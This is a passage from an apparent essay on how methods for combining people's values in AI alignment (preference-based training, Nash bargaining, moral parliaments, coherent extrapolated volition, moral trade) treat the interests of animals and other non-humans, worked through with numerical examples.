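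Yet choices can still carry some information about how strongly people care, because people hesitate over things they hardly care about. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, modelled raters who choose more consistently the more they care, with a number β for how decisive they are overall. If we use the weights from Case 1 in their model and set β to 10, the cosmopolitans choose ending the practice 88% of the time and the others choose it 47.5% of the time, so 51.6% of the pooled ratings favour ending it. When β is 100, the cosmopolitans always choose ending it but the others do so only 27% of the time, and the pooled figure falls to 34%, so the minority wins only when the majority's choices are inconsistent enough.

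Gölz and colleagues measured the damage by a ratio they call distortion, the best achievable average satisfaction divided by what the trained model delivers. If each person supplies one comparison, every method has a worst case of at least about β/2, so at a β of 10, people could be five times as satisfied on average as the method makes them. Standard training has a worst case of at least roughly β, and a much higher one if developers also require the model to stay close to its original behaviour. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for responses that no other response would beat on average, achieves the best possible worst case. But it does little to help a small minority with decisive opponents, because when one response beats each of the others by a majority, the method always gives that response.

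Collecting slightly more information would help. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that, under some assumptions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to work out how preferences are distributed, and that the time a rater takes can reveal how strongly they feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also pairs ratings by the same person to get closer to the true average. In Case 1, such methods would move training from counting people towards adding up how strongly they feel, and the practice would end.

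Other proposals avoid relying on a single average. Siththaranjan and colleagues had the scoring function estimate a range of scores for each response, so that developers could avoid responses that some raters might find very bad. They tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. Judging responses by the bottom of the range cut the share of cases in which the function preferred the harmful answer from 25% to 13%. The same method might give a low score to a response that appals a tenth of raters, but it might also give a low score to one that offends a tenth of raters by defending animals. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) sets out conditions for replacing the single scoring function with a small set that represents people in proportion to their numbers. One function out of ten would then still represent the cosmopolitan view. This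 approach suits a chatbot that can give different people different answers better than it suits a decision like Case 1, where the practice either continues or stops.

Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that the AI maximise total satisfaction without letting anyone's fall below a chosen floor. In their data from 2,387 people who rated chatbot responses, maximising the total, standard training and imitating a lottery each left some people worse off than random answers would have. A floor prevented this, though it left everyone else somewhat less satisfied. But it protects the people who care about animals rather than the animals themselves. An AI could bring one of these people back above the floor by giving them what they want on taxes or schools, while leaving the practice they object to unchanged.

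The results of all these methods also depend on who the raters are. Pauketat and her co-authors found that vegetarians and vegans were twice as common among their Prolific participants as in their representative sample. A developer who switched from one kind of pool to the other could therefore double or halve the weight of some views about animals without meaning to.

### What developers have asked the public

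AI developers have occasionally asked the public about a model's values more directly. In 2023, the developer Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants could vote on existing statements or add new ones. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, which Anthropic condensed into 75 principles.

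None of the 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) mentions animals or the welfare of AI systems. Several mention humans, including one that favours the response that "most contributes to the good of humans". A few, such as the principle against endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty, could cover animals if a model read them broadly. The document doesn't list the original statements, so someone may have proposed a rule about animals that didn't win enough support. The 58 principles Anthropic wrote didn't mention animals either, and one favoured responses that avoid implying an AI has any desire or emotion.

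For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four responses to each of a series of prompts. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying OpenAI's existing rules, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI chose the prompts and mentions none about animals or digital minds in its account of the method. Participants could explain their rankings and write their own criteria, but someone who cares about hens has little reason to mention hens when ranking answers about politics.

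People do express views about animals when asked. In 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,057 people in 67 countries, this time with the Earth Species Project, which builds AI to decode animal communication. Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* reports that more than 90% strongly or somewhat believed that animals have their own languages, cultures and emotions. Earth Species Project (2025) also reported strong support for giving animals a say in democratic decisions. A survey about animals prompts people to think about them, so these answers may overstate how much weight people would give animals when writing rules for a chatbot. But participants' silence about animals in the developers' exercises is poor evidence that they don't care, and an AI that learned from those exercises would treat the silence as indifference.

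### Whether preferences about others should count

So far every rule has counted the cosmopolitans' concern for non-humans like any other preference. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) against counting preferences of this kind like any other. He distinguished personal preferences, which are about what you have or do, from external preferences, which are about what other people should have. He thought a sum that includes external preferences no longer treats people as equals. If racists want black citizens to have less, counting that preference gives those citizens' interests less weight because others despise them.

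Dworkin applied the argument to altruistic preferences too. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. He argued that counting their support is double counting, because each swimmer then benefits from somebody else's preference as well as their own. He doubted that democratic votes could separate personal from external preferences in practice, and saw individual rights as protection against the results.

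An AI with access to people's reasons might be able to separate what they want for themselves from what they want for others, and count only the first. It would then ignore the wish of the 51% to see the other 49% suffer, which is a strong point in favour of the idea. In Case 1, however, it would ignore everything the cosmopolitans want, because their 2.0 is all concern for others, while the majority's 0.9 comes from a benefit to themselves. The practice would therefore continue, by 0.9 to 0. In Case 2, non-humans would get no resources.

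The obvious reply is that nobody can be counted twice without first being counted once. The swimmers have their own votes, which an admirer's support adds to, but a hen has no vote, so her interests enter the sum only through a cosmopolitan's concern. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart also disputed the argument as it applies to people. He held that counting an admirer's support counts the admirer once, and that leaving it out would not count the admirer at all.

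Dworkin's argument therefore works best where everyone affected has standing. Designers could try to keep its benefits by discarding only malicious preferences, as Harsanyi proposed for sadism and envy. That would preserve the cosmopolitans' 2.0. But the designers would then have to judge which preferences are malicious, and one reason for combining people's values was to avoid imposing the designers' own morality. Neither Dworkin's version nor Harsanyi's can work on pooled ratings as developers now collect them because, as *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* notes, raters have no way to separate what they want for themselves from what they think is good for the public.

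### The penalty on altruists

Counting concern for others may also be unfair to the people who have it. The AI researcher Abram Demski raised this worry in *Comparing Utilities*, an essay on how to combine different people's values. If an AI treats an altruist's concern for others as part of the altruist's own satisfaction, it can satisfy the altruist by giving things to everyone else.

Suppose Anna and Ben share 10 units, and the value of any amount to the person who receives it is its square root. Anna cares only about her own share, a. Ben gives equal weight to Anna's share and his own, b. The sum of their values is

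√a + (½√a + ½√b) = 1.5√a + 0.5√b

which is largest when Anna gets 9 units and Ben gets 1. If Ben had been as selfish as Anna, they would have got 5 each. The selfish person comes out best because everyone's values, including the altruist's, pull resources towards her.

A reader of the essay replied that nothing has gone wrong. Ben really does want Anna to do well, so he gets part of what he wants when she does, and a group trying to satisfy its members should take that into account. That is true, but Ben himself would choose an even split. By his own values, the even split is worth about 2.24 and the 9–1 split only 2. The rule gives him less than he wanted for himself because he is generous.

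The penalty also gives people a reason to hide their concern or get rid of it. A defender of extrapolation can answer that an AI should go by what people would want without this incentive. That might work for a superintelligence, but it offers little protection when the AI learns from what people report.

People who care about non-humans face a slightly different penalty, which is less influence on other issues. Each cosmopolitan in Case 1 has 0.80 of their concern left for all other issues, compared with 0.99 for each of the 90. A cosmopolitan therefore has about a fifth less influence than one of the 90 on schools, taxes or health care. Ending the practice counts in the sum as something the cosmopolitans have received, although the relief goes to the animals.

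The simplest fix would be to count only what people want for themselves. Ben would get his 5 units, because Anna already speaks for her own interests. But this is Dworkin's filter again, and it would remove the only weight non-humans have.

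## Bargaining, vetoes and moral parliaments

A majority can outvote the people who care about non-humans, and adding up everyone's values can give them everything or nothing. Neither rule needs their consent, but a bargain does. Anyone can refuse a deal that leaves them worse off than no deal, so even a small group can hold out for something. An AI would work out which deal people should reach and then carry it out, so eight billion people wouldn't have to negotiate.

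In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems facing people with conflicting values should approximate the agreements rational parties would reach. But agreement may not be a good model for how people think about animals. In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Harry Lloyd argues that a related theory of moral psychology can't easily explain people's judgments about animals or future generations. Neither can negotiate, so animals get only what some human asks for on their behalf.

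### The Nash bargaining solution

A bargaining problem consists of the outcomes the parties could agree on and a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) describes two prominent ways of choosing an outcome. The standard one comes from the mathematician John Nash, who proposed it in 1950. It maximises the product of everyone's gains over the disagreement point. If u is the value a person puts on the outcome and d is the value they put on the disagreement point, the product for the 100 people in the running example is

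(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (u₁₀₀ − d₁₀₀)

If anyone gains nothing, the product is zero, so the solution never leaves one person without a gain when everyone could gain something. Unlike with a sum, the choice of outcome also doesn't depend on the scale of each person's numbers. Doubling all of one person's numbers doubles the product for every outcome, so the same outcome still comes first, and nobody has to compare the strength of one person's feelings with another's.

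In Case 2, suppose that values are linear and that without a deal nobody gets any of the 100 units. If non-humans get x units and the 90 split the rest equally between their private ends, the product is

x^10 × ((100 − x) / 90)^90

which is largest when 10/x = 90/(100 − x), so x is 10. If the 90 have one shared end instead, each of them values the whole remainder, and the product becomes x^10 × (100 − x)^90. That differs only by a constant factor, so non-humans get 10 units again. They also get 10 if everyone values resources at the square root of the amount, because the new product is just the square root of the old one.

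Maximizing the sum of everyone's utilities gave non-humans all 100 units when the other 90 people had private goals, and none when those 90 shared a goal. Under the Nash solution, each person in effect controls one unit, so the ten cosmopolitans together give non-humans ten units in either case.

Non-humans get much more if the majority's wants have a limit. If each of the 90 wants nothing beyond half a unit, 45 units satisfy them all. Giving them more would not increase the product, so the other 55 units go to non-humans. If the majority's values instead follow a square root, so that each extra unit matters less to them but they always want more, non-humans still get only 10 units.

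*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares Nash's solution with two other bargaining rules, which divide the units differently. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could possibly gain, and the egalitarian solution makes the smallest gain as large as possible. The two rules agree in Case 2 because every party could gain at most 100 units. Both give each end the same amount, however many people hold it. Non-humans therefore get about 1.1 units if the 90 have private ends, which makes 91 ends in total, and 50 units if the 90 share one end.

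Some philosophers like the Nash solution because it divides resources in proportion to support. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, applied it to one person who is unsure which moral theory is right, treating the theories as the bargainers. In their example, a donor can fund work on poverty or on animal welfare and doesn't know how much animal suffering counts. If his values are linear and the disagreement point is the worst outcome for each theory, the solution splits his budget in proportion to how probable he finds each theory. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend a bargaining approach partly because of this proportionality.

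Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found that when values are linear, the Nash solution ranks a guaranteed split of the budget equally with a weighted lottery for all of it. In Case 2, a guaranteed 10 units for non-humans would be no better than a 10% chance of all 100. This is a drawback because people who want to split a budget usually don't want to gamble it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a rule that maximises expected value, but the published version of their paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, leaves the choice open.

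### What happens if there is no deal

The answer of 10 units depended on nobody getting anything if talks fail. Other disagreement points give very different answers in Case 2.

| If there is no deal | Units for non-humans, 90 with private ends | Units for non-humans, 90 with one shared end |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets anything | 10 | 10 |
| The 90 keep 80 units and the other 20 go unused | 2 | 2 |
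| Nobody gets anything, and non-humans suffer a harm that 5 units would offset | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| A randomly chosen person decides, linear values | 10 | 10 |
| A randomly chosen person decides, square-root values | 12.3 | 2.6 |

If the 90 already hold most of the resources, the parties bargain only over what remains, and non-humans get a tenth of that. Under the third disagreement point, the cosmopolitans accept worse terms because they have the most to lose if talks fail. This gives other parties a reason to threaten harm. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* treats a disagreement point as suspect if one side chose it only because the other would give in.

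The random choice explains the widest gap in the table. If the 90 share one goal, each of them has a 90% chance of getting all 100 units without a deal, so they lose little if bargaining fails. If they have private goals, each has only a 1% chance, so a bargain that gives everyone something is worth far more to them.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt considered three kinds of disagreement point: the worst available outcome for each party, a random choice of who decides, and an independent default such as doing nothing. They found none uniquely compelling. For an AI, according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, the designer must specify the disagreement point but usually leaves it implicit.

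Using "do nothing" as the default if bargaining fails is often bad for animals, even though it sounds neutral. In Case 1, this default lets the harmful practice continue. The 90 already have what they want on that issue and gain nothing from a deal about it, so bargaining doesn't end the practice. If the default is instead the worst outcome for each side, the Nash solution gives a 10% chance that the practice ends, the same as drawing a name at random.

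A commenter on Arbital's page about CEV suggested another baseline. If the purpose is to prevent conflict over AI, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect. Equal weights would not do this, because they would sharply reduce the influence of almost every AI researcher, investor and regulator. But under the commenter's baseline, the weight given to concern for animals would depend on how powerful the people who hold it are, as well as on how many of them there are.

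### Which compromise people prefer

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people's judgments fit the Nash product better than a sum. They asked American adults to advise a local health department on which of three proposals was the "best compromise" for three groups of equal size. In one scenario, one proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two, while another cut it by $51 for everyone. The unequal proposal has the larger sum, 203 against 153, but the equal one has the larger product, 132,651 against 10,201.

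When the Nash product and the sum favored different options, participants mostly chose the Nash option. Without visual aids, 54% of answers matched the Nash choice and 17% matched the sum. With charts, 67% to 76% matched the Nash choice, even though the researchers had designed one type of chart to represent the sum. The Nash product also did better than a rule that helps the worst-off group most and a sum with a penalty for inequality.

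Some participants may not have followed the numbers. In control scenarios, where the product and the sum favoured the same proposal, people without charts chose it only 42% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

The two rules disagreed in 0.7% of the cases the researchers built from the Moral Machine data about self-driving cars, but in 15% of those built from a collection of everyday dilemmas. The rules disagree completely in Case 2.

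These results suggest that people want compromises that don't leave any group with almost nothing, but they are weaker evidence about non-humans. In Moore et al.'s experiment, the groups were the same size, every proposal gave each group at least a small benefit, and all of the benefits went to the groups themselves rather than to anyone outside the negotiation. So nobody knows whether participants would have thought the ten cosmopolitans were entitled to a tenth of the resources.

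### Moral parliaments

Nash's formula gives an outcome without describing any negotiation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) sketched a less formal alternative, developed with Toby Ord, for someone unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to how probable the person finds it. The delegates bargain and then vote. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* quotes an example in which someone gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to maximising total welfare. That person might live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on preventing human extinction. Arbital suggests using the same model for CEV, with delegates who represent people.

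Under ordinary voting, 51 delegates who agreed with each other would have no reason to negotiate with the other 49. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) therefore have the delegates bargain believing that a lottery will settle the vote, so that an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. The option with the most votes actually wins, but the delegates are imaginary, so the method can assume they never learn this.

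Newberry and Ord's example is Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of the 100 delegates in her moral parliament, 40 count only human welfare, 30 count the welfare of vertebrates, 10 count the welfare of all animals, including clams, and 20 think eating pork is always wrong. The first group wants the pie and the second wants the linguine. Only the 10 delegates who count all animals strongly object to the clams, and nobody strongly objects to the curry. Those 10 have a reason to bargain for the curry, and the others have reasons to avoid their least favourite dish, so Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose curry.

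A committed minority benefits mainly because its delegates can use their limited influence on the issue they care about most. Suppose the delegates for the 100 people in Case 1 are also deciding whether to build a stadium. Each of the 90 puts 0.15 of their concern on building it, and the ten would rather not build it. The ten offer to vote for the stadium if the 90 vote to end the harmful practice.

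- Each of the 90 gives up a 90% chance of keeping the practice, worth 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. In return, their chance of getting the stadium rises from 90% to 100%, worth 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015.
- Each of the ten raises the chance of ending the practice from 10% to 100%, worth 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18. They lose a 10% chance of stopping the stadium, worth at most 0.08, since they have only 0.80 of their concern left for everything else.

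Both sides gain, so all 100 vote to end the practice. The offer would work with any issue on which each of the 90 puts more than 0.09. The offer also depends on the delegates' false belief about the lottery. If the 90 knew that the larger side always wins, they would see that they could have the stadium anyway, and the ten would have nothing to offer.

A parliament that considers Case 1 alone does no better than a majority vote, because the ten have no other votes to trade. A contributor to the *Polymath-style attack* discussion raised this problem using an example with two theories and a single decision. Option A is vastly worse than option B under one theory and a tiny bit better under the other, which is slightly more probable, so the parliament picks A.

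Newberry and Ord accept that when a parliament makes decisions separately, the resulting series can be worse, by every theory's standards, than another series it could have chosen. Putting more decisions on the agenda helps, but the complete solution is a single negotiation about everything, which no human could work through. That is a serious objection for someone like Kira choosing dinner. It is a weaker objection for a superintelligence, though the designers would have even less chance of checking the result.

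### Coherence in CEV

The original 2004 version of CEV had a looser rule. Yudkowsky wrote that a strong and consistent preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference held by 60%. In his account, a more settled philosophy behind a wish also makes it more coherent, while active disagreement makes it less so. He gave no formula for how many weak wishes equal one strong one.

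He did say the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about a specific future, and that it should be "conservative about saying 'yes'" while listening carefully for "no". In his example, there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. The AI probably shouldn't encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecake that exists.

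The same reasoning could apply to insects or digital minds. If most people would come to care about insects only after changes that their present selves couldn't understand, the AI might stop someone from torturing trillions of insects, but it would need much more agreement before filling planets with happy insects.

This makes the rule better at stopping cruelty than at funding welfare. If the AI's users wanted it to build conscious beings for them to hurt, a strong objection from 10% of humanity might be enough to stop it. In Case 2, however, the 10 want to fund non-human welfare with resources that the 90 want for other things. There is no broad agreement to do this, and the 90 can use the same rule to block it.

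The 2004 rule is harder to apply to cruelty that already exists. Ending the practice in Case 1 prevents something, so under the rule it should need less agreement. But the AI would have to interfere with what people are already doing, and Yudkowsky wanted it to leave things alone where people's wishes don't cohere. If the AI leaves farms alone, the hens stay in their cages. He also thought that ruling out a narrow range of possible futures should take less agreement than ruling out a wide one, so a ban on one type of cage should pass more easily than an end to animal farming.

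In the same document, Yudkowsky made these rules on coherence and influence optional. He had come to see CEV as a starting procedure for finding out what humanity wants, which might then write quite different rules. Requiring compromise at the start could make it too hard to reach better rules later. He reclassified the original rules as features of a pleasant place to live, which the starting procedure might include only if they didn't get in the way. CEV therefore doesn't guarantee animal advocates a right to block cruelty.

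### Whether a small group can protect animals

Yudkowsky later argued more confidently on Arbital that a vegan or animal-rights activist shouldn't need to seize control of CEV to make it protect animals. He doubted that most people would get "huge amounts of utility from hurting animals" once a superintelligence existed, so he thought even a small group strongly opposed to it should be decisive.

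People who want animals protected may have to use some of their negotiating strength to get that protection. Yudkowsky thought this "pretty reasonable" if the majority doesn't care about animals. One of his reasons for not giving animals votes of their own was that people who don't care about them might consider it unfair to build protection in from the start.

The Nash solution allows a rough test of both claims. Suppose the ten and the 90 disagree about every issue, negotiate over all of them at once, and would get nothing without a deal. They can settle each issue partway. Let m be the share of concern that each of the 90 puts on keeping the practice, and p the proportion of the practice that the deal ends. If the ten spend all their strength on this issue, the solution maximises

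p^10 × (1 − m × p)^90

which gives p = 0.1/m, or 1 if that is smaller. The ten can therefore end the whole practice as long as it makes up no more than a tenth of what the 90 care about. In Case 1, m is only 0.01, so Yudkowsky's first claim holds with plenty of room to spare.

The ten give up more than "some negotiating strength" suggests. In this example, they get the practice ended but lose every other dispute, whereas they would have won a tenth of those disputes if they had been indifferent to non-humans. They still prefer the deal, because ending the practice is worth 0.20 to them and winning a tenth of the other disputes is worth only 0.08. Real groups also agree about many things, so the sacrifice would be smaller.

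Whether it is fair to treat concern for hens as one more cause depends on whom the procedure should be fair to. It seems fair to the 100 humans, because people who want old cathedrals preserved would also have to use their influence on that. But unlike a cathedral, a hen can be hurt if nobody bargains for it. Humans injured by a practice can bargain for themselves, while hens have no part in the bargaining and rely on people who give up their say on schools and taxes to protect them.

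### When the majority has a lot to gain

Yudkowsky tested his own claim against a much harder case he called the "selfish bastards" problem. In it, 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would happily live in a world where they could create and hurt artificial people, as long as they kept their own rights. They would enjoy being "God-Emperors" so much that their preference would outweigh the minority's objection even in a moral parliament.

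Suppose each of the 90 puts 0.5 of their concern on owning artificial people, and each of the ten puts 0.9 on preventing it. The Nash solution then gives p = 0.1/0.5, so the ten can prevent only a fifth of the slavery even if they give up everything else. Bargaining protects non-humans from people who hardly care about a harmful practice, but much less from people who badly want it.

Yudkowsky thought the usual reasons for sharing control don't hold in this case. The AI's builders might want to be fair to the other 90%, but that leaves out fairness to the artificial people. By assumption, the 90% never supported or permitted the project, so the builders wouldn't betray any supporters by refusing to share control. The builders also can't justify sharing control as deferring to a wiser process, because the process has reached an answer that is terrible by their own standards.

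His remedy has three stages. The AI first works out CEV for everyone. It then extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution, and lets them approve or reject the result without changing it. If they reject it, the AI falls back on extrapolating everyone again, but discards the parts of their extrapolated minds that would act alone and without caring about others if they had unchecked power. The contributors vote on this version too, and if they reject it, the AI shuts down safely so that people can think again.

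Two details limit the contributors' power. The AI removes any hope they have of getting a better deal from the fallback, so they reject only results too horrible to allow. It also removes everyone else's worries about the check, so the threat of a veto doesn't shape the first result. Yudkowsky saw a kind of poetic justice in the fallback, because a person who thinks the powerful may act without regard for others has no grounds to complain when others exclude that part of them.

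The remedy would probably work in the case he designed it for, provided the contributors cared about artificial people. It is less reliable for animals. A person might be fair to every human but indifferent to hens, and whether the fallback removes that indifference depends on whether "others" includes hens. The contributors might also approve a future with factory farms because they had grown up with them. If they rejected both versions, the AI would shut down and factory farming would continue.

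The check also gives up some of CEV's appeal. Yudkowsky argued that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, whereas the check gives a veto only to the contributors. That may be justified to prevent slavery, but it makes the protection of non-humans depend partly on who builds the AI.

### People who want others to suffer

Thomas Cederborg showed in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that a tiny minority that wants others to suffer could be just as dangerous as the large majority in the selfish bastards case. This is because delegates in the moral parliament bargain as if their own votes might be drawn in a lottery to decide the outcome, which makes the disagreement point a randomly chosen dictator.

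Cederborg imagined a few fanatics who believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment possible, and whose delegates plan to vote for it. Everyone else's delegates believe that even a few votes create a real chance of this outcome, so they agree to vote for a lesser punishment if the fanatics' delegates do the same. The lesser punishment then wins with nearly everyone's support. It can be almost unimaginably bad, as long as the AI can devise something far worse.

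Bostrom wanted to forbid blackmail in the parliament, but that wouldn't help here because the fanatics would choose the worst punishment even if nobody offered them anything.

A note that Yudkowsky added to Arbital in 2023 gives a simpler version. Suppose 1% of people want to create hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 to each of the other 99% and a world with nothing in it is worth 0, a random dictator is worth

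0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to each of them. They would be better off with nothing at all. The 1% could therefore demand every resource in existence in exchange for not doing harm, and the others would still come out slightly ahead.

How much the 1% would get depends on the bargaining rule and on what else they want. If they would be equally happy with some harmless use of the resources, the Nash solution gives them only 2%, about twice their share of the population. But if they want only the opposite of what everyone else wants, no deal can benefit both sides, and everyone else stays at −0.01.

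The danger is greater for non-humans, because fewer people would bargain to protect them. Suppose one of the 90 indifferent people in the running example instead wants non-humans to suffer, and that the cosmopolitans consider hell for non-humans 100 times as bad as heaven for them is good. To each cosmopolitan, the random dictator is now worth

0.10 × 1 + 0.89 × 0 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.90

Without the sadist it would be worth 0.10. The 89 who remain indifferent lose nothing if the sadist wins, so they have no reason to help the ten offer the sadist concessions. The ten have to make the concessions alone, and they would accept some torture of non-humans to avoid a small chance of much more.

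In the 2023 note, Yudkowsky conceded that Cederborg had given more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the starting point for negotiation. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He also thought CEV probably wasn't a good thing for humans of ordinary intelligence to attempt.

Cederborg pointed out that simply removing the lottery would again let any majority that held together, however narrow, do whatever it liked to everyone else. His repair keeps the parliament but limits which preferences count. The AI considers a preference about a particular person, such as Steve, only if the preference expresses concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI considering it. The fanatics' wish to punish him fails both tests, so their delegates have nothing to threaten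 him with.

As written, the rule protects only people whose values the AI combines. Steve has a say over preferences about him, but a hen has no such say, so the sadist's wish to hurt her would still count. If designers extended the rule to hens, the AI would ignore that wish but still count the cosmopolitans' concern, which Dworkin's filter would have excluded. The AI would also have to judge what is good for a hen and what she would approve of, since she can't say.

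Even the extended rule wouldn't end the practice in Case 1. The 90 people want cheap eggs and have no desire for hens to suffer. Because their preference isn't about hens, it would still count in full.

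## Moral trade: buying protection for non-humans

Voting, adding up and bargaining each settle everyone's disputes through a single procedure. People with different values can also make smaller deals among themselves, without a formula or an AI. Someone who cares about animals can offer something to someone who doesn't, in return for protecting them. In Case 1 of the running example, the 90 care so little about keeping the harmful practice that a small offer could be enough to get them to give it up.

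### Giving up meat for a gift to the poor

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade that differences in the parties' moral views make possible. In Ord's example, Victoria is a vegetarian because farm animals suffer, and she gives about $100 a year to charities that fight poverty. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to such charities. He eats meat because it's slightly more convenient, and he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty and that Paul will become a vegetarian.

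Both are pleased with the trade, though neither has changed the other's mind. Paul's small sacrifice sends several hundred dollars a year to a cause he cares about, and Victoria roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering at a modest price. Ord's definition also covers deals in which only one side has a moral motive. For example, Victoria could pay someone to stop eating meat if that person would rather have the money.

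Even direct opponents can trade. Ord imagines two colleagues who are each about to give $1,000 to charities on opposite sides of the gun control debate. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they both give to Oxfam instead. Such a deal makes the world better in both traders' view, but it may not help the others they care about. If a supporter of hen welfare and a supporter of egg farmers both gave to Oxfam, the hens would be no better off.

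Many people seem willing to make such deals. Pelc, in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, surveyed about 4,300 Americans in 2024 and asked whether they would redirect a political donation to a neutral cause if an opponent did the same. In the first survey, 86% agreed when the donations were to political parties, and 73% when they were to groups on either side of the abortion debate. In the second, run in the last days of the presidential campaign, 83% agreed to the party version, including 78% of strong partisans and 88% of moderate ones.

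The offers were hypothetical, and the gap between Californians' votes and their egg purchases is a reason to be careful with answers that require no sacrifice. Pelc also told some participants that members of Congress trade votes, expecting this to make the idea seem normal, but it made them less willing to trade.

### Checking what people would have done anyway

Victoria can't watch Paul eat, so she has to trust him to do what he promised. Ord calls this factual trust. It is harder to establish than trust in a shop, because the deal continues for years and the buyer isn't present when the seller delivers. Friends may simply believe each other, but strangers could show receipts for their donations, or each deposit money that they would forfeit if they broke the deal. In Pelc's first survey, distrust of the other side was the most common specific worry.

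Counterfactual trust is harder to establish. Victoria needs to know that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway, and Paul needs to know that she wouldn't have increased her donations anyway. A contract can't settle this, and Paul himself may not know what he would be doing in three years without the deal. Ord thinks the problem is smallest in short deals between friends, or between people known to be honest.

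The same uncertainty creates a perverse incentive. If enough people are willing to pay others to be vegetarian, someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop. Jeff Kaufman, in *Counterfactual Trust* (2014), compares this with a neighbour who proposes to add a second storey that would block your view of the sea, then offers to drop the plan for a fee. If he wants the extra storey, and you value the view more than he values the space, paying him makes you both better off. But he may have drawn up the plan only to get your money, and you can't easily tell.

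Ord accepts that such incentives could remove a significant part of the value of moral trade, but he doubts they would make things worse overall, because people would stop making offers if they believed the offers did harm. That seems too confident when there are many buyers. Each offer may do some good by itself, while the market as a whole draws in people who would never otherwise have eaten meat.

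### Case 1 as a trade

Suppose the ten cosmopolitans offer to give way on other issues, such as taxes or schools, if the 90 agree to end the harmful practice. Suppose also that for every unit of concern the ten lose on those issues, the 90 together gain one. If each of the ten gives up 0.10 units, the 90 gain 1.0 in total, or about 0.011 each.

| | Gives up | Receives | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
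| Each of the 10 | 0.10 on other issues | 0.20, because the practice ends | 0.10 |
| Each of the 90 | 0.01, because the practice ends | About 0.011 on other issues | About 0.001 |

Everyone gains, so nobody has a reason to refuse. The ten could offer as little as 0.09 each, which would only just compensate the 90, or as much as 0.20, which would leave the ten with no gain. The smallest offer that would compensate the 90 depends only on what they would lose, so the ten would have to give up little to end a practice that causes terrible suffering but benefits the 90 only trivially.

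On these assumptions, a trade is possible exactly when adding up everyone's concern would favour ending the practice. If the practice ends because of the sum, the ten give up nothing, but in a trade each must give up at least 0.09 of the 0.80 they have for everything else.

The ten also need something to give up. As in the stadium example, a promise to give way is worthless if the majority would win anyway. If the ten would otherwise win a tenth of the disputes on other issues, those wins are worth 0.08 to each of them, just short of the least the 90 would accept. The trade therefore works best when the ten already have some influence, or when they can concede things that matter more to the 90 than to themselves. If each of the ten gives up 0.20, the most they would give, the deal is still possible even if each unit they give up is worth only 0.45 to the 90.

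Equal payments stop working if a few people depend on the practice. Suppose three of the 90 are farmers who each value keeping it at 0.30. Full compensation would be 3 × 0.30 + 87 × 0.01 = 1.77, which the ten could afford at about 0.18 each. But if they split that equally among the 90, each farmer would get only about 0.02 and would refuse. The ten would have to pay the farmers far more than the other 87, who would then have a reason to exaggerate how much they need the practice.

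If a majority vote is enough to end the practice, the ten could pay much less. They need only 41 of the 90 to vote with them, and compensating those 41 would take 41 × 0.01 = 0.41, or about 0.04 from each of the ten. The other 49 would lose their small benefit without compensation. Ord warned that moral trade can make things worse by the standards of people outside the deal, though he thought this unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views took part.

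### Deep ecologists and animal welfarists

Paul had no objection to vegetarianism, and the 90 have no wish to see non-humans suffer. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, considered a sharper conflict. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild nature as it is, including the suffering it contains. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if most wild habitats disappear. In the example, the two sides are racing to build the first AI with general human-level abilities, and the winner will decide what happens to nature. Each side has a 50% chance of winning. If winning is worth 100 to either side and losing is worth 0, the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

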